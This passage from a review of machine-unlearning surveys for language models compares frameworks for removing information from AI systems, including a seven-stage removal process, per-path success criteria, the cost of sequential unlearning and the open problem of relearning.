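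In five of the ten rows, the evidence came before the claim, so a more careful search would have found it. New research overtook the other claims within about a year, in one case within the same month. The table includes only claims that someone later tested or corrected, so it can't show how long a typical sentence in these surveys stays true.

### What the 2026 surveys add

Xu and colleagues make the largest change, because they treat the model as one part of a system in which document stores, saved conversations, temporary copies and other agents can reintroduce a fact that was removed from the model. They divide removal into seven stages: request, scope, localize, execute, propagate, verify and maintain. The propagation stage deals with copies elsewhere in the system, and the maintenance stage checks that later updates do not bring the information back.

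Xu and colleagues also set out what a developer would have to show to claim success. The developer first sets limits on how much of the target's influence may remain, how useful the system must still be, and how much else may change. The system must stay within all three limits whenever the developer tests it, and the limit on remaining influence applies separately to every path through which the information could reappear and to every kind of access or attack. Suppose a clinic asks for a patient's record to be removed from an assistant that could reveal it through the model, the document store or a saved conversation. If the developer tests two kinds of access on each path, once immediately and once after a month, that gives 12 measurements of remaining influence. The claim fails if any one of them exceeds the limit, and it is unsupported if any path is left untested. The benchmark scores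 in earlier surveys are mostly averages, which can hide one bad result.

In 2025, Ren and colleagues worried about unlearning requests that arrive one after another. If each round of unlearning reduces a model's utility by 3 percent, 20 rounds reduce it by about 45 percent. They suggested storing the forget data in a retrieval system that recognizes related questions and tells the model to keep the answer confidential, so that each new request only needs a new entry. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, however, that store is one more place where the information survives.

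Shankar and colleagues mainly add the attacker's point of view, matching each kind of harmful material to the access needed to exploit it. Lizzo and Heck add less new material, and in January 2026 they still listed resistance to relearning as an open problem.

Some of the early advice has lasted. Sijia Liu and colleagues urged researchers to test unlearned models with attacks as well as ordinary questions, and the 2026 surveys all treat recovery of forgotten information as a central test. Liu and colleagues also asked researchers to state exactly what a model should forget and keep, and Xu and colleagues make this the first step in judging any method.

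Ren and colleagues' complaint about model size also still applies. In June 2025, they observed that most experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones companies deploy. Thirteen months later, the largest model in *LACUNA* had 7 billion parameters.
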